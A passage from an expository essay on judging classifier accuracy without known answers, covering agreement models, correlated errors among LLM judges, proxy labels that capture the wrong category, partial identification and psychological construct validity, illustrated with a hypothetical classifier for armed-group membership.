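$$c_{ij} = \pi(1-\pi)(2g_i)(2g_j) = 4\pi(1-\pi)\,g_i g_j.$$

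Three judges give three covariances. When half of the cases are positive, $4\pi(1-\pi)$ equals 1, and the equations have a simple solution:

$$g_1^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}, \qquad g_2^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{23}}{c_{13}}, \qquad g_3^2 = \frac{c_{13}\,c_{23}}{c_{12}}.$$

Three judges with balanced accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have gaps of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so their covariances are 0.48 (first and second), 0.32 (first and third) and 0.24 (second and third). Somebody who knew only these covariances could calculate $g_1^2$ as 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which gives the first judge a gap of 0.8 and a balanced accuracy of 0.9. The other two formulas recover the other judges' balanced accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7.

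The formulas give only the squares of the gaps, so positive and negative could be swapped, as in the previous section. Judges with balanced accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same covariances as judges with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) deals with this by assuming that more than half of the judges do better than chance, which the votes cannot confirm.

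The base rate must also be known or estimated. Without it, the covariances still rank the judges by balanced accuracy, because $4\pi(1-\pi)$ is the same for every pair. Jaffe and his co-authors estimate the base rate from how the votes of three judges vary together, and can then calculate sensitivity and specificity separately. This requires the judges to be independent in threes as well as in pairs.

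Rare categories require far more data. Suppose the judges in the example have equal sensitivity and specificity, and a developer wants to estimate the first covariance with a standard error of a tenth of its value. According to the variance formula of Parisi and colleagues, the developer needs about 330 cases when the classes are balanced and about 6.4 million when the base rate is 0.1%.

### When judges share errors

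Now suppose that the first two judges share some of their errors, perhaps because both rely on the same informer. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on 2% of cases. Suppose they are both wrong on 5%, although neither judge's own accuracy has changed. They now agree on 80% of cases instead of 74%, and their covariance rises from 0.48 to 0.60. The formulas give different results:

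| Judge | True balanced accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if the first two share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Second | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Third | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

When two of the three judges tend to make the same errors, the formulas overestimate their accuracy and underestimate that of the independent judge. This happens because the formulas treat the extra agreement between the first two as evidence of accuracy, and the third judge's lower agreement with them as evidence of inaccuracy.

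If the shared errors are equally common in both classes, the votes contain no sign of the problem. Three judges can vote in eight combinations, and three independent judges with the inflated accuracies would produce each combination exactly as often as the actual judges do. The eight frequencies must add up to 100%, so only seven are free to vary. The independence model also has seven unknowns (the base rate, three sensitivities and three specificities), so it can usually fit the data well whether or not it is true.

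Rare categories make the problem worse. At a base rate of 0.1%, $4\pi(1-\pi)$ is only 0.004, so the covariance from real detection almost disappears, while the covariance from shared errors does not shrink in the same way. In the balanced example, the first two judges were wrong together on an extra 3% of cases. At the 0.1% base rate, shared errors on an extra 12 cases in 100,000 would distort the estimates just as much, even if the developer knew the base rate. Two programs that search phone records for couriers could easily both mistake that many of the same lorry drivers for couriers.

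### Looking for dependence in the votes

A fourth judge makes some shared errors visible. Under independence, every covariance is a product of two gaps and a common factor, so for any four judges

$$c_{12}\,c_{34} = c_{13}\,c_{24} = c_{14}\,c_{23}.$$

If the example includes another judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.75, and all errors are independent, each product is 0.096. If the first two judges share errors as before, the first product rises to 0.12 and the other two stay at 0.096. Because the products are unequal, at least one pair of judges must be dependent.

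Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, turn this check into a score for each pair of judges by summing the mismatches over all choices of two other judges. They use the scores to sort judges into groups. In their model, the judges in each group follow a hidden source, such as a common teacher, and make independent errors in doing so. The sources also err independently of each other. They can therefore apply the older methods twice, first to estimate how well each judge follows its source and then to estimate how accurate each source is.

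They tested this on classifiers that detect cancer mutations in DNA, using three data sets for which competition organisers had released the true labels. On the first, which had 124 classifiers, high scores reliably indicated that a pair's errors were dependent. The group model's combined labels had balanced error rates of 1.6%, 2.3% and 1.8% on the three sets, compared with 1.7%, 2.8% and 2.3% for a method that assumes independence. In simulations with 20 judges, the group model came close to the best possible result when six or fewer judges shared a source. With larger groups, it was harder to work out which judges belonged together.

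The scores cannot reveal a source that all the judges share. Suppose that four analysts work from the same intelligence report, which has a balanced accuracy of 0.8. They misread it independently, and their balanced accuracies measured against the report are 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.75. The three products will match perfectly and the formulas will return these four figures, but the analysts' balanced accuracies measured against the truth are only 0.74, 0.68, 0.62 and 0.65. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish a single shared source from the true label. The same problem arises when all the judges respond to the wrong property, as a later section discusses.

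*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) proposes a test for whether judges' errors are independent that needs only three judges. The share of positives in a finite sample is one whole number divided by another. But when errors are correlated, the formula that assumes independence nearly always gives a base rate containing an irrational square root, which no real sample could have. The researchers admit that the test has limited practical use, because errors in a real sample are almost never exactly uncorrelated. The test can also miss large shared errors, as it would in the three-judge example, where the estimated base rate is exactly one half.

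They also conjecture that if all four trios from a set of four judges give consistent estimates, the judges' errors must be uncorrelated. The shared report is a counterexample to the conjecture as they state it, because all four trios would give the same estimates, all of them too high.

Medical researchers have long faced these problems. They call methods that treat a patient's disease status as unobserved latent class models. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tests are often dependent because they measure the same biomarker, or because they all detect severe cases more easily than mild ones. Researchers can add terms to the model for this dependence, but the data may not be sufficient to estimate them. Four tests give 15 free frequencies, and the independence model has nine unknowns. Adding a separate dependence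 term for each of the six pairs of tests in each class raises the number of unknowns to 21. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, note that the data then no longer yield a unique estimate.

A common alternative, described in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, is to model each patient as having a hidden trait, such as severity, that affects the results of several tests. This leaves fewer unknowns to estimate, but researchers have to assume how the trait affects the results.

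In simulations, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence biased the accuracy estimates and produced intervals that missed the true values too often, but was still much better than treating one imperfect test as ground truth. It also found that allowing for dependence between tests in patients who have the disease reduced precision only slightly, and recommends doing so even when researchers are unsure whether any dependence exists. That is good advice when the likely causes of dependence are well understood, as they are for many blood tests. It is less clear what to put in the model for judgements about a person's intentions.

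### Asking the same model repeatedly

A developer who has only one language model can ask it about each case several times and treat the answers as votes. The answers vary because the model generates them partly at random. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models each rate 250 items ten times under each of three prompts, for 52,500 ratings in all. The models judged whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with the reference answer, and people had already labelled each item.

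If $N$ ratings have an average correlation of $\rho$ among items with the same true label, their average is only as precise as that of

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ratings. On the part of the data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlations were between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten ratings were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. More ratings would not have helped much, because $N_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is 2 when the correlation is 0.50.

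Zhang and Martinez then hid the human labels and fitted a statistical model in the style of Dawid and Skene to estimate how often each language model accepted wrong answers. The 95% interval missed the rate calculated from human labels in all 42 combinations of language model, prompt and data set. The statistical model also underestimated the sum of the two error rates every time, typically by 0.31. A language model that misjudges an item tends to misjudge it all ten times, and this consistency raises the statistical model's estimate of its accuracy.

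Their own model allows for the correlation. Each item has its own chance of being accepted, and these chances vary around one average for right answers and another for wrong ones. Within each group, the chances follow a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and a single correlation parameter sets how widely they spread in both groups. They prove that five ratings per item are enough to identify the error rates in nearly all cases, provided the language model accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. With four ratings, two solutions can both fit.

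The new intervals contained the correct false acceptance rate in 19 of 21 cases on the balanced data, but their average width was 53 percentage points. On the harder data, they contained it in only 12 of 21 cases. Most of the failures came when the language models had no reference answer and accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. The statistical model assumes that they accept right answers more often, and in those cases it ranked the answers the wrong way round.

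The result also depends on the shape of the curve. If a language model always accepts answers containing a certain mistake, its ratings of those answers will look just like its ratings of correct ones. Only the assumed curve then determines how many of the unanimous cases count as errors. Zhang and Martinez's model did badly at high correlations even on data simulated from the model itself. With a correlation of 0.90, ten ratings per item and error rates that added up to 0.25, it underestimated that sum by 0.19 on average.

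### Shared errors among different language models

Using different models should help if their errors are less alike. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven developers. The main task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli used 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and counted the most popular label as correct. Each judge was wrong on 28% to 36% of the items.

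All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so by the formula above, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, only slightly more than the best single judge at 71.8%. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same error rates should have been right on about 94%.

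More than one label may be defensible for some of these items, but that cannot explain most of the result. On the 179 items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. On a different task, with fixed answers about which of two responses was better, it was equivalent to 1.99.

The Dawid-Skene method was right on 70.7% of the main items, slightly worse than a simple majority vote. On a task about choosing the likelier of two hypotheses, it beat the majority vote by 0.8 points. Weighting the judges by their known accuracy didn't help much either, because weighting cannot add information that the panel lacked.

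In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found less dependence among ten judges made from five smaller models, each with two different prompts. They tested the judges on 1,133 pairs of responses where they already knew which response was better. The average error correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Ignoring this correlation can make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. In samples of 100 pairs from one type of task, treating all 1,000 votes as independent gave a significant result in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each pair was counted once.

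More accurate judges were not more independent. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on 400 of the pairs, but their error correlation was 0.56, making them equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. Combining six leading models with the five smaller ones raised this effective number to 3.83, but the larger panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. The effective number measures how much the judges' errors overlap, so adding weak judges that make different mistakes can raise it.

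Hossain and colleagues simulated a failure in which judges who favour a response because of its position are wrong together. They reversed the reference answer on up to 20% of 2,000 pairs, choosing pairs where the reversal would make these judges wrong. The majority was then wrong more often, but the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which raised the formula's estimate of the panel's worth from 3.4 independent judges to 6.0.

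### Why measuring dependence requires known answers

Both studies could count shared errors only because they had an answer key. Without one, researchers can measure how often judges agree but can't calculate how strongly their errors are correlated. Kohli's nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong, but the votes alone don't distinguish these 29 from the other 290.

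A developer could measure the correlation on a task with known answers and assume that it also holds on the task of interest. Hossain and colleagues advise against this when the task or the panel is substantially different. For three of Google's Gemini models, they found a correlation of 0.42 on one data set and 0.32 on another, though both tasks involved choosing the better of two responses. For a developer who wants to detect secret intentions, the two tasks would differ much more, because the cases with known answers might be people who confessed or hid their intentions badly. Judges may share few errors on such cases but many on people who hide their intentions well.

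It is safer to calculate how the estimates change with different amounts of shared error. In the three-judge example, suppose a developer observes a covariance of 0.60 between the first two judges and believes that up to 3% of cases could be extra shared errors. The first judge's balanced accuracy then lies between 0.90 and 0.95. With a limit of 5%, the lower end falls to 0.87. The developer cannot work out the limit from the votes, and has to justify it from what is known about the judges, such as whether they read the same files or learned from the same data.

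## Why statistical correction cannot show which category was learned

Judges who share a few errors distort estimates of their accuracy. The problem is worse when all the judgments or labels reflect a different category from the one the developer has in mind. The correction methods then work as intended but estimate accuracy for the wrong category.

### Members and associates

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 people in a town belong to an armed group. Another 310 people are often in contact with members because they are relatives, neighbours or shopkeepers. Ten of the members avoid such contact, so the town has 400 "associates", of whom 90 are members. Analysts have only records of contacts, and they label as "members" the 80 associates whose files happen to reach their desks. The choice is effectively random, so about 18 of the 80 will really be members.

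A developer applies PU learning to these labels. Every associate had the same 20% chance of getting a label, so SCAR holds for associates. If the features separate associates from everyone else, the program will find a region of 400 people that contains all the labels, with a fifth of the people in it labelled. It will estimate a base rate of 4% and learn to flag all 400. Since it flags every labelled case held out for testing, the precision formula gives 0.04 × 1 / 0.04, or 100%.

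| | PU estimate | True value for associates | True value for members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Precision | 100% | 100% | 22.5% |
| AUC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Every estimate is right for associates. But the developer wanted members, and 310 of the 400 people flagged are not members.

### The argument

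The example illustrates a general argument:

1. The guarantees of PU learning, noise correction and agreement models hold for any hidden category that satisfies their assumptions.
2. A rival category can satisfy those assumptions as well as the intended one, or better.
3. The observed data are then the same whichever of the two categories the developer believes the classifier has learned.
4. A good corrected score therefore does not show that the classifier learned the intended category.

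The guarantees are this general because their proofs do not depend on the category's name. In noise correction, for example, suppose the analysts label everyone in the town and mark 80% of associates and 1% of other people as members, which comes to 4.16% of the town. With those error rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a base rate of 4%, the correct rate for associates. Measured against membership, the same labels have a sensitivity of 72.1% and a false alarm rate of 3.47%, and the formula gives 1%, the correct rate for members. The developer cannot determine from the labels alone which pair of error rates to use.

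Some methods, such as the logical constraints of Platanios and colleagues, include information about what the category means. If the developer knows that no member of the category is under 12, the classifier is wrong to flag a ten-year-old. But the developer has to supply that knowledge, and it rules out only the rival categories that conflict with it.

The labelling process tends to create a rival category that satisfies the assumptions. Whatever the analysts look for is itself a category, and their labels are probably closer to a random sample of that category than of the intended one. In the town, SCAR is true of associates but false of members, since the ten members who avoid contact could never get a label and most of the labelled people are not members.

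Agreement models have the same problem. Suppose three judges each flag 90% of associates and 2% of other people, and their errors about association are independent. An agreement model will correctly estimate those rates. Measured against membership, however, each judge has a sensitivity of only 81% and a false alarm rate of 4.8%, and their errors are far from independent because all three tend to flag the same 310 people. As with the analysts who all worked from one intelligence report, adding a fourth judge of the same kind would not reveal that the judges are detecting association rather than membership.

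The data are the same under both readings, because a second town in which all 400 associates are members could have identical phone records and labels. Any program will produce the same output for both towns, so somebody who thought the two possibilities equally likely before seeing the corrected score should still think so afterwards.

### Cases where researchers could check

Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, distinguishes the latent class, which the model recovers, from the true class, and calls the error that results from the difference "invalidity". Building on a result by Uebersax, Spencer shows that this error usually makes judges look better than they are. In the town, for example, a judge flags 9,590 of the non-members 2% of the time and the other 310 non-members 90% of the time, so the false alarm rate for membership must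 be higher than 2%. The result requires that judges flag people in the latent class more often than they flag other people, and that the true label makes no further difference to their flags once the latent class is known. When the model includes other features of the cases, the error can instead make judges look worse than they are.

Spencer takes one example from *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (Pepe and Janes, 2007), which analyzed results from three hearing tests and a reliable reference test on 666 people. According to the reference test, the first hearing test wrongly flagged 40.1% of people with normal hearing, but the agreement model estimated 12.9%. The model underestimated both kinds of error for all three tests, and estimated that 54% of people had impaired hearing when the reference test found 42%. The hearing test results can be described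 either as shared errors or as agreement about some category other than impaired hearing.

In the other example, the rival category is easier to guess. Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau (2008), in *Good item or bad—can latent class analysis tell?*, compared survey answers from University of Maryland graduates with the university's records. The survey asked about bad grades in three different ways. Of the graduates who had received a D or an F, 26.2% did not admit it when asked directly, but the agreement model estimated this figure at only 2.1%. People who hide or forget a bad grade probably do so each time they are asked, so the model's category seems to be the graduates who admit to a bad grade. The error rates that Spencer lists imply that about 60% of the graduates had a bad grade, while the model's category contained about 45%.

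### Evidence that could separate the two readings

The argument so far applies to the data the developer already has. New evidence could still show that the classifier has learned the wrong category, and the developer can look for it in three obvious places.

Knowing the true status of a few people might be enough to show which category the classifier learned, but it matters who they are. Confirmed members are little help, because the classifier flags 90% of them, as a good detector of members would. Randomly chosen non-members don't help much either, since only about three in every hundred are associates. People the classifier has flagged are more useful. If investigators established the true status of five of them, chosen at random, the chance that all five would be members is about 1 in 1,700, so the five cases would almost certainly refute the claim of 100% precision. Investigators would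 have to establish membership from something other than contacts, and they could not use five people who had confessed instead, because people who confess are not a random sample of those flagged.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, recommend random checks of this kind for LLM judges that decide whether AI agents have completed their tasks. In one simulation, correcting the judge's verdicts with 600 earlier human labels left the estimated success rates off by 19 percentage points on average. When people instead labelled a random 12% of the new tasks, the average error was about 2 points. They note that this depends on the human labels being valid. In the town, an auditor who went by contacts would confirm all 400 people as members.

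Outside knowledge of the base rate can also reveal that a classifier has learned the wrong category. If a captured payroll shows that the group has 100 members in the town, no more than 100 of the 400 people flagged can be members, so precision is at most 25%. The total number of bad grades in the university's records would have exposed the problem in the survey in the same way, even without matching records to individuals. This works only if the outside figure uses the intended definition and the two categories differ in size by more than the figure's margin of error. If the analysts' labels had come from a group of 100 relatives, of whom 20 were members, the estimated base rate would have been exactly right, but the precision would have been 20%.

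The third possibility is to compare several unlike proxies. A similar proxy, such as contacts on social media, would probably find the associates again. Suppose instead that the agency obtains payment records that identify 80 of the 100 members and nobody else, and that 72 of those 80 are associates. Only 18% of the people flagged would then appear in the payment records. Contacts and payments therefore do not measure the same thing, but the developer could still argue that most members are unpaid. Settling this requires knowing how the group pays its members, or having some other reason to expect different results from members and associates. The next section covers such evidence.

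An agreement model can also hide a divergence in what the tests measure by treating it as error. Ngwewondo, Mbah and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular, parasitological and clinical diagnosis of female genital schistosomiasis*, fitted such a model to three tests on 143 women in Cameroon. The tests looked for parasite DNA in genital swabs, visible lesions, and parasite eggs in urine. The researchers defined the hidden category as genital disease. They included the urine test because the infection causes the disease, which is medically reasonable, but this test mainly detects eggs from an active infection, and women with genital disease can test negative on it. The three tests might therefore agree best about who is infected, and the accuracy estimates reported for genital disease would then be estimates for infection.

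### Reporting every accuracy that fits

A more cautious approach is to report every value that is consistent with the data and with assumptions the developer can defend. Statisticians call this partial identification. For the classifier that flags 400 people in the town, the results would be:

| What the developer assumes | Possible precision for membership |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% to 100% |
| The town has 100 members | 0% to 25% |
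| The town has 100 members, and the classifier flags at least 80 of them | 20% to 25% |
| The labelled people are a random sample of members, and members are separable from non-members | 100% |

The true value, 22.5%, is in every range except the last, which requires the strongest assumptions. If the developer knew only that the town had 80 to 150 members and that the classifier flagged at least 80% of them, the range would be 16% to 37.5%.

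*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) examines how much a developer can learn without any assumptions about errors. Suppose a judge answers ten questions, four with "a" and six with "b". Before the developer sees the answers, there are 286 possible evaluations. Each gives the number of questions whose right answer is "a", how many of those the judge got right, and how many of the "b" questions the judge got right. After the developer sees the answers, 35 evaluations remain, because anywhere from zero to four of the "a" answers could be right, and anywhere from zero to six of the "b" answers. Those 35 still include a perfect score and a score of zero.

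Disagreement between judges rules out more. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), also by Corrada-Emmanuel, uses 25 comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers. One judge preferred answer A 5 times and answer B 10 times, and called 10 ties. The other preferred A 4 times and B 18 times, and called 3 ties. Suppose both judges were right on more than two thirds of the comparisons of each kind (A better, B better, and tied). The second judge chose A only 4 times, so A could be better at most 5 times. Similarly, the second judge's 3 ties allow at most 4 true ties, and the first judge's 10 choices of B allow B to be better at most 14 times. These limits add up to only 23 of the 25 comparisons, so whatever the right answers are, at least one judge was right on no more than two thirds of the comparisons of some kind.

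The paper's stronger claim, that the two graders could not both have been right more than half the time on every kind of case, is mistaken. If A was the right choice 6 times and B 15 times, with 4 ties, both graders could have been right on at least two thirds of each kind.

An alarm based on this logic never goes off by mistake, but it can only detect disagreement. If three programs all flagged the same 400 people in the town, their answers would be consistent with perfect accuracy. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that logic cannot be used to detect when judges all agree on a mistaken ground truth, or to show that a test is valid.

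Narrowing the range requires some information about error rates. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that without this information, the votes of a panel of language models are consistent with every base rate from 0% to 100%, because the votes might be unrelated to the truth. Assuming that positive cases get at least as many votes on average as negative ones does not help, because the averages could still be equal.

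Lower limits on a model's accuracy help bound how common a category is. In one paper's example, GPT-4 labeled 56.2% of a set of responses toxic. If it correctly labels at least 79.5% of toxic responses, at most 70.7% of the responses can be toxic (56.2 / 79.5). If it correctly labels at least 87.1% of harmless ones, at most 50.3% can be harmless (43.8 / 87.1), so at least 49.7% are toxic. Allowing for sampling error in the two limits widens the range to 46.8%–74.4%. Experts had judged 65.0% of the responses toxic. Votes from two other models did not narrow the range. If the models' ranges had not overlapped, at least one of the assumed limits would have been wrong.

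Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, calculates similar ranges for a medical test's sensitivity. Simply comparing the test with an imperfect reference test overstated its sensitivity under a range of assumptions about how many cases the reference missed.

These ranges allow for uncertainty about error rates, but the labels used to measure those rates still determine which category is being estimated. Chen and colleagues report a range for whatever the experts counted as toxic. If an agency measured its classifier's error rates on people whom analysts had labelled by their contacts, it would get a range for the number of associates.

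Error rates measured on one set of cases may also be wrong for another. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis in which three LLM judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes when the record of an agent's actions was short, but only 18% to 48% when it was long. An agent that produces longer records would look worse than it is. They suggest correcting the judge's verdicts only for the kinds of record on which people have measured its errors, and allowing for any success rate on the rest. In a small simulated example, successes on the measured kinds made up 44.5% of all the agent's tasks, and another 20% of tasks were of unmeasured kinds. Anywhere from none to all of that 20% could have been successes, so the overall success rate was between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Applying the error rates for short records to every task gave 43.1%, which is below that range.

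## Construct validity in psychological testing

In the town with the armed group, the agency could not tell whether phone contacts or payment records were the better sign of membership without knowing something about how members live. Psychologists have the same problem with anxiety, intelligence and depression. Some tests have a criterion, an outcome that everyone accepts as the standard. For example, an employer who hires workers using a block-handling test can later compare their scores with their output. Psychologists cannot check an anxiety score this way because they cannot observe anxiety directly.

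*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes how to validate a test when there is no adequate criterion to compare it with. The paper grew out of the work of an American Psychological Association committee that spent four years deciding what developers should investigate before publishing a test.

### Tests without a criterion

The committee distinguished four types of validation. In predictive validation, a psychologist compares test scores with a later outcome, such as success in a job. In concurrent validation, the psychologist compares them with something measured at about the same time, such as a psychiatric diagnosis. In content validation, the psychologist defines a body of material, such as a list of spelling words, and shows that the questions are a fair sample of it. Construct validation is for tests where nobody accepts any criterion or body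 of material as fully adequate.

Treating an imperfect criterion as ground truth is a mistake, which Cronbach and Meehl illustrate with an imagined test for "compulsive rigidity". In the test, counting the dots in a figure is a sign of rigidity, and the criterion is a psychiatrist's rating. One patient does not count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid. The psychiatrist explains that the patient seemed easy-going but leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is no better a sign of rigidity than counting dots. If several tests and the psychiatrist's ratings all correlate, we should conclude that they have something in common, not that the tests are valid because they agree with the psychiatrist.

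A measure can become more trustworthy than the criterion that first justified it. People originally judged temperature by touch, and accepted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch. They then found that different observers got the same readings, that samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and that gas pressure rose almost in a straight line with the reading. Physicists later explained these findings by the motion of molecules. Today, if a thermometer and a hand disagree, we believe the thermometer. A classifier could in principle become more trustworthy than its proxy labels in the same way, but its developer would need evidence beyond agreement with those labels, comparable to the consistent melting points.

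### The nomological net

Cronbach and Meehl call the set of laws in which a construct occurs its nomological net ("nomological" means "concerning laws"). These laws, which can be rough tendencies, connect the construct to things people can observe, the construct to other constructs, or observations to each other. On this view, saying what anxiety is means stating the laws that involve it, so the concept is vague while psychologists know few of them.

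To validate a test, a psychologist adds the claim that the test measures the construct, works out what the net then predicts, and collects data. Cronbach and Meehl give an invented example. Scores on test X have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 is none.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would dread failure too. Further studies find that X correlates:

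- 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by members of the student's fraternity
- 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair the student's thinking
- 0.68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire
- hardly at all with social class, career aims or values.

Patients with anxiety disorders also have the highest average test score, followed by patients with depression, people without a diagnosis, and psychopaths. An ambitious student has no particular reason to think less clearly during electric shocks, and a test of ambition ought to correlate with career aims. No single finding is decisive, but together the findings fit anxiety much better than ambition.

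Cronbach and Meehl list several other kinds of evidence. Psychologists can compare the scores of groups that should differ on the construct, as when churchgoers and other people filled in a scale of attitudes to the church. They can check whether the items correlate with one another, whether scores are stable, and whether scores change after an intervention. They can also watch people take the test. If many wrong answers on a mathematics test come from misreading the questions, a low score doesn't necessarily mean that someone is poor at mathematics.

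The theory behind a test determines which results support it. Stable scores support a test of a lasting trait but count against a test of passing moods. A correlation that the theory predicts can also be too strong. Older children should find an intelligence test item easier, but if success on it correlated at 0.95 with age, the item would be measuring little except age. Similarly, if a classifier for membership of an armed group flagged everyone who attended a certain mosque and nobody else, the developer should suspect that it detects attendance rather than membership.

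Cronbach and Meehl wanted psychologists to estimate how valid a test is, not just declare it valid. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two scores have in common. Suppose a test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity. Then at least 16% of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, perhaps 36% is relevant. The share that reflects creativity would then be between 36% and 84%. The lower limit is tentative, because the test and the task might have something other than creativity in common.

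Construct validation requires users to agree on the theory. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean physical attacks and another includes repressed hostility, they can look at the same data and disagree about whether a test measures aggressiveness. Lavender's developers had this problem with the word "operative".

### When a prediction fails

Suppose a psychologist predicts that scores on a depression test will fall after a new treatment, and they don't. There are three possible explanations:

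1. The test does not measure depression.
2. The theory is wrong, because the treatment does not relieve depression.
3. The study was badly designed, for instance because it ended too soon.

When a test does not show the expected effect of a treatment, that result alone cannot establish whether the test or the treatment is at fault. The test is more likely to be at fault if many other studies have found that the treatment works, while the treatment is more likely to be at fault if the test has a long record of successful predictions. Cronbach and Meehl think most cases in psychology fall between these extremes, so the researcher has to choose whether to revise the test or the theory. The researcher then has to check the revision against new data, because a revision made to fit the old data will fit them whether or not it is right.

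Only researchers have this freedom. Cronbach and Meehl say that anyone who wants to use a published test should treat negative evidence as a "stop sign" until somebody has resolved the conflict. Until there is good evidence for a test, users should treat its results as suggestions to confirm by other means, not as a basis for final decisions.

Cronbach and Meehl would also require new data from anyone who defended SKYNET's high score for a journalist by widening the definition of a courier. That person would have to test the wider definition on new cases before counting the journalist as a success.

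### How a shared method can imitate a shared trait

Two depression questionnaires may correlate because both measure depression, or because some people choose the more negative answer to any question. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats every test as a combination of a trait and a method, both of which affect the scores. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and calculate the correlations among all the measures.

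In this invented example, a researcher measures depression and anxiety, each by a questionnaire and by an interview:

| | Depression, questionnaire | Anxiety, questionnaire | Depression, interview | Anxiety, interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, questionnaire | (0.85) | | | |
| Anxiety, questionnaire | 0.67 | (0.85) | | |
| Depression, interview | 0.42 | 0.21 | (0.74) | |
| Anxiety, interview | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | (0.74) |

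The figures in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations we would expect if people took the same test twice. Campbell and Fiske compare the other figures in four ways:

- Two measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially. Here they correlate at 0.42. This is evidence of convergent validity.
- That figure should be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by different methods. It is, since 0.42 is higher than 0.21.
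- It should also be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method. It isn't, since the two questionnaires correlate at 0.67 and the two interviews at 0.50.
- The traits should be related in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses. Checking this requires at least three traits.

The last three comparisons concern discriminant validity, or whether a measure is distinct from measures of other things. The evidence for it in this table is mixed. The measures distinguish depression from anxiety, but two traits measured by the same method correlate more strongly than one trait measured by two methods.

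The table comes from a simple model. In each questionnaire, 36% of the variation in scores reflects the trait, 49% reflects the person's general way of answering questionnaires, and 15% is chance. In each interview, 49% reflects the trait, 25% the interviewer's general impression of the person, and 26% chance. The two traits correlate at 0.5. The correlation between the questionnaires is therefore

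$$0.36 \times 0.5 + 0.49 = 0.67,$$

of which 0.49 comes from the method. If depression and anxiety were completely unrelated, the questionnaires would still correlate at 0.49. A researcher who had only the questionnaires could not tell what the 0.67 meant. It would also arise if the method had no effect and the two traits correlated at 0.79.

An example from Campbell and Fiske shows how a single correlation can mislead. A study of 57 people looked for a general attitude to authority. In interviews, attitudes to one's father and to one's boss correlated at 0.64, which seems to support the idea. But attitudes to the boss correlated more strongly, at 0.76, with attitudes to peers, who have no authority. The study also measured the same attitudes with a checklist of descriptive words. The interview and checklist measures of attitude to the boss correlated at -0.10. A high correlation was unlikely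 because the checklist was unreliable, but there was no sign that the two methods were measuring the same attitude.

Most of the other matrices Campbell and Fiske found were also discouraging. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The best results came from 124 trainee clinical psychologists, who were rated on 22 traits by themselves, by teammates who had lived with them for six days, and by assessment staff. Self-ratings and teammates' ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.46. For 13 of the 22 traits, agreement on the trait was clearly higher than the correlations with other traits for every pair of methods.

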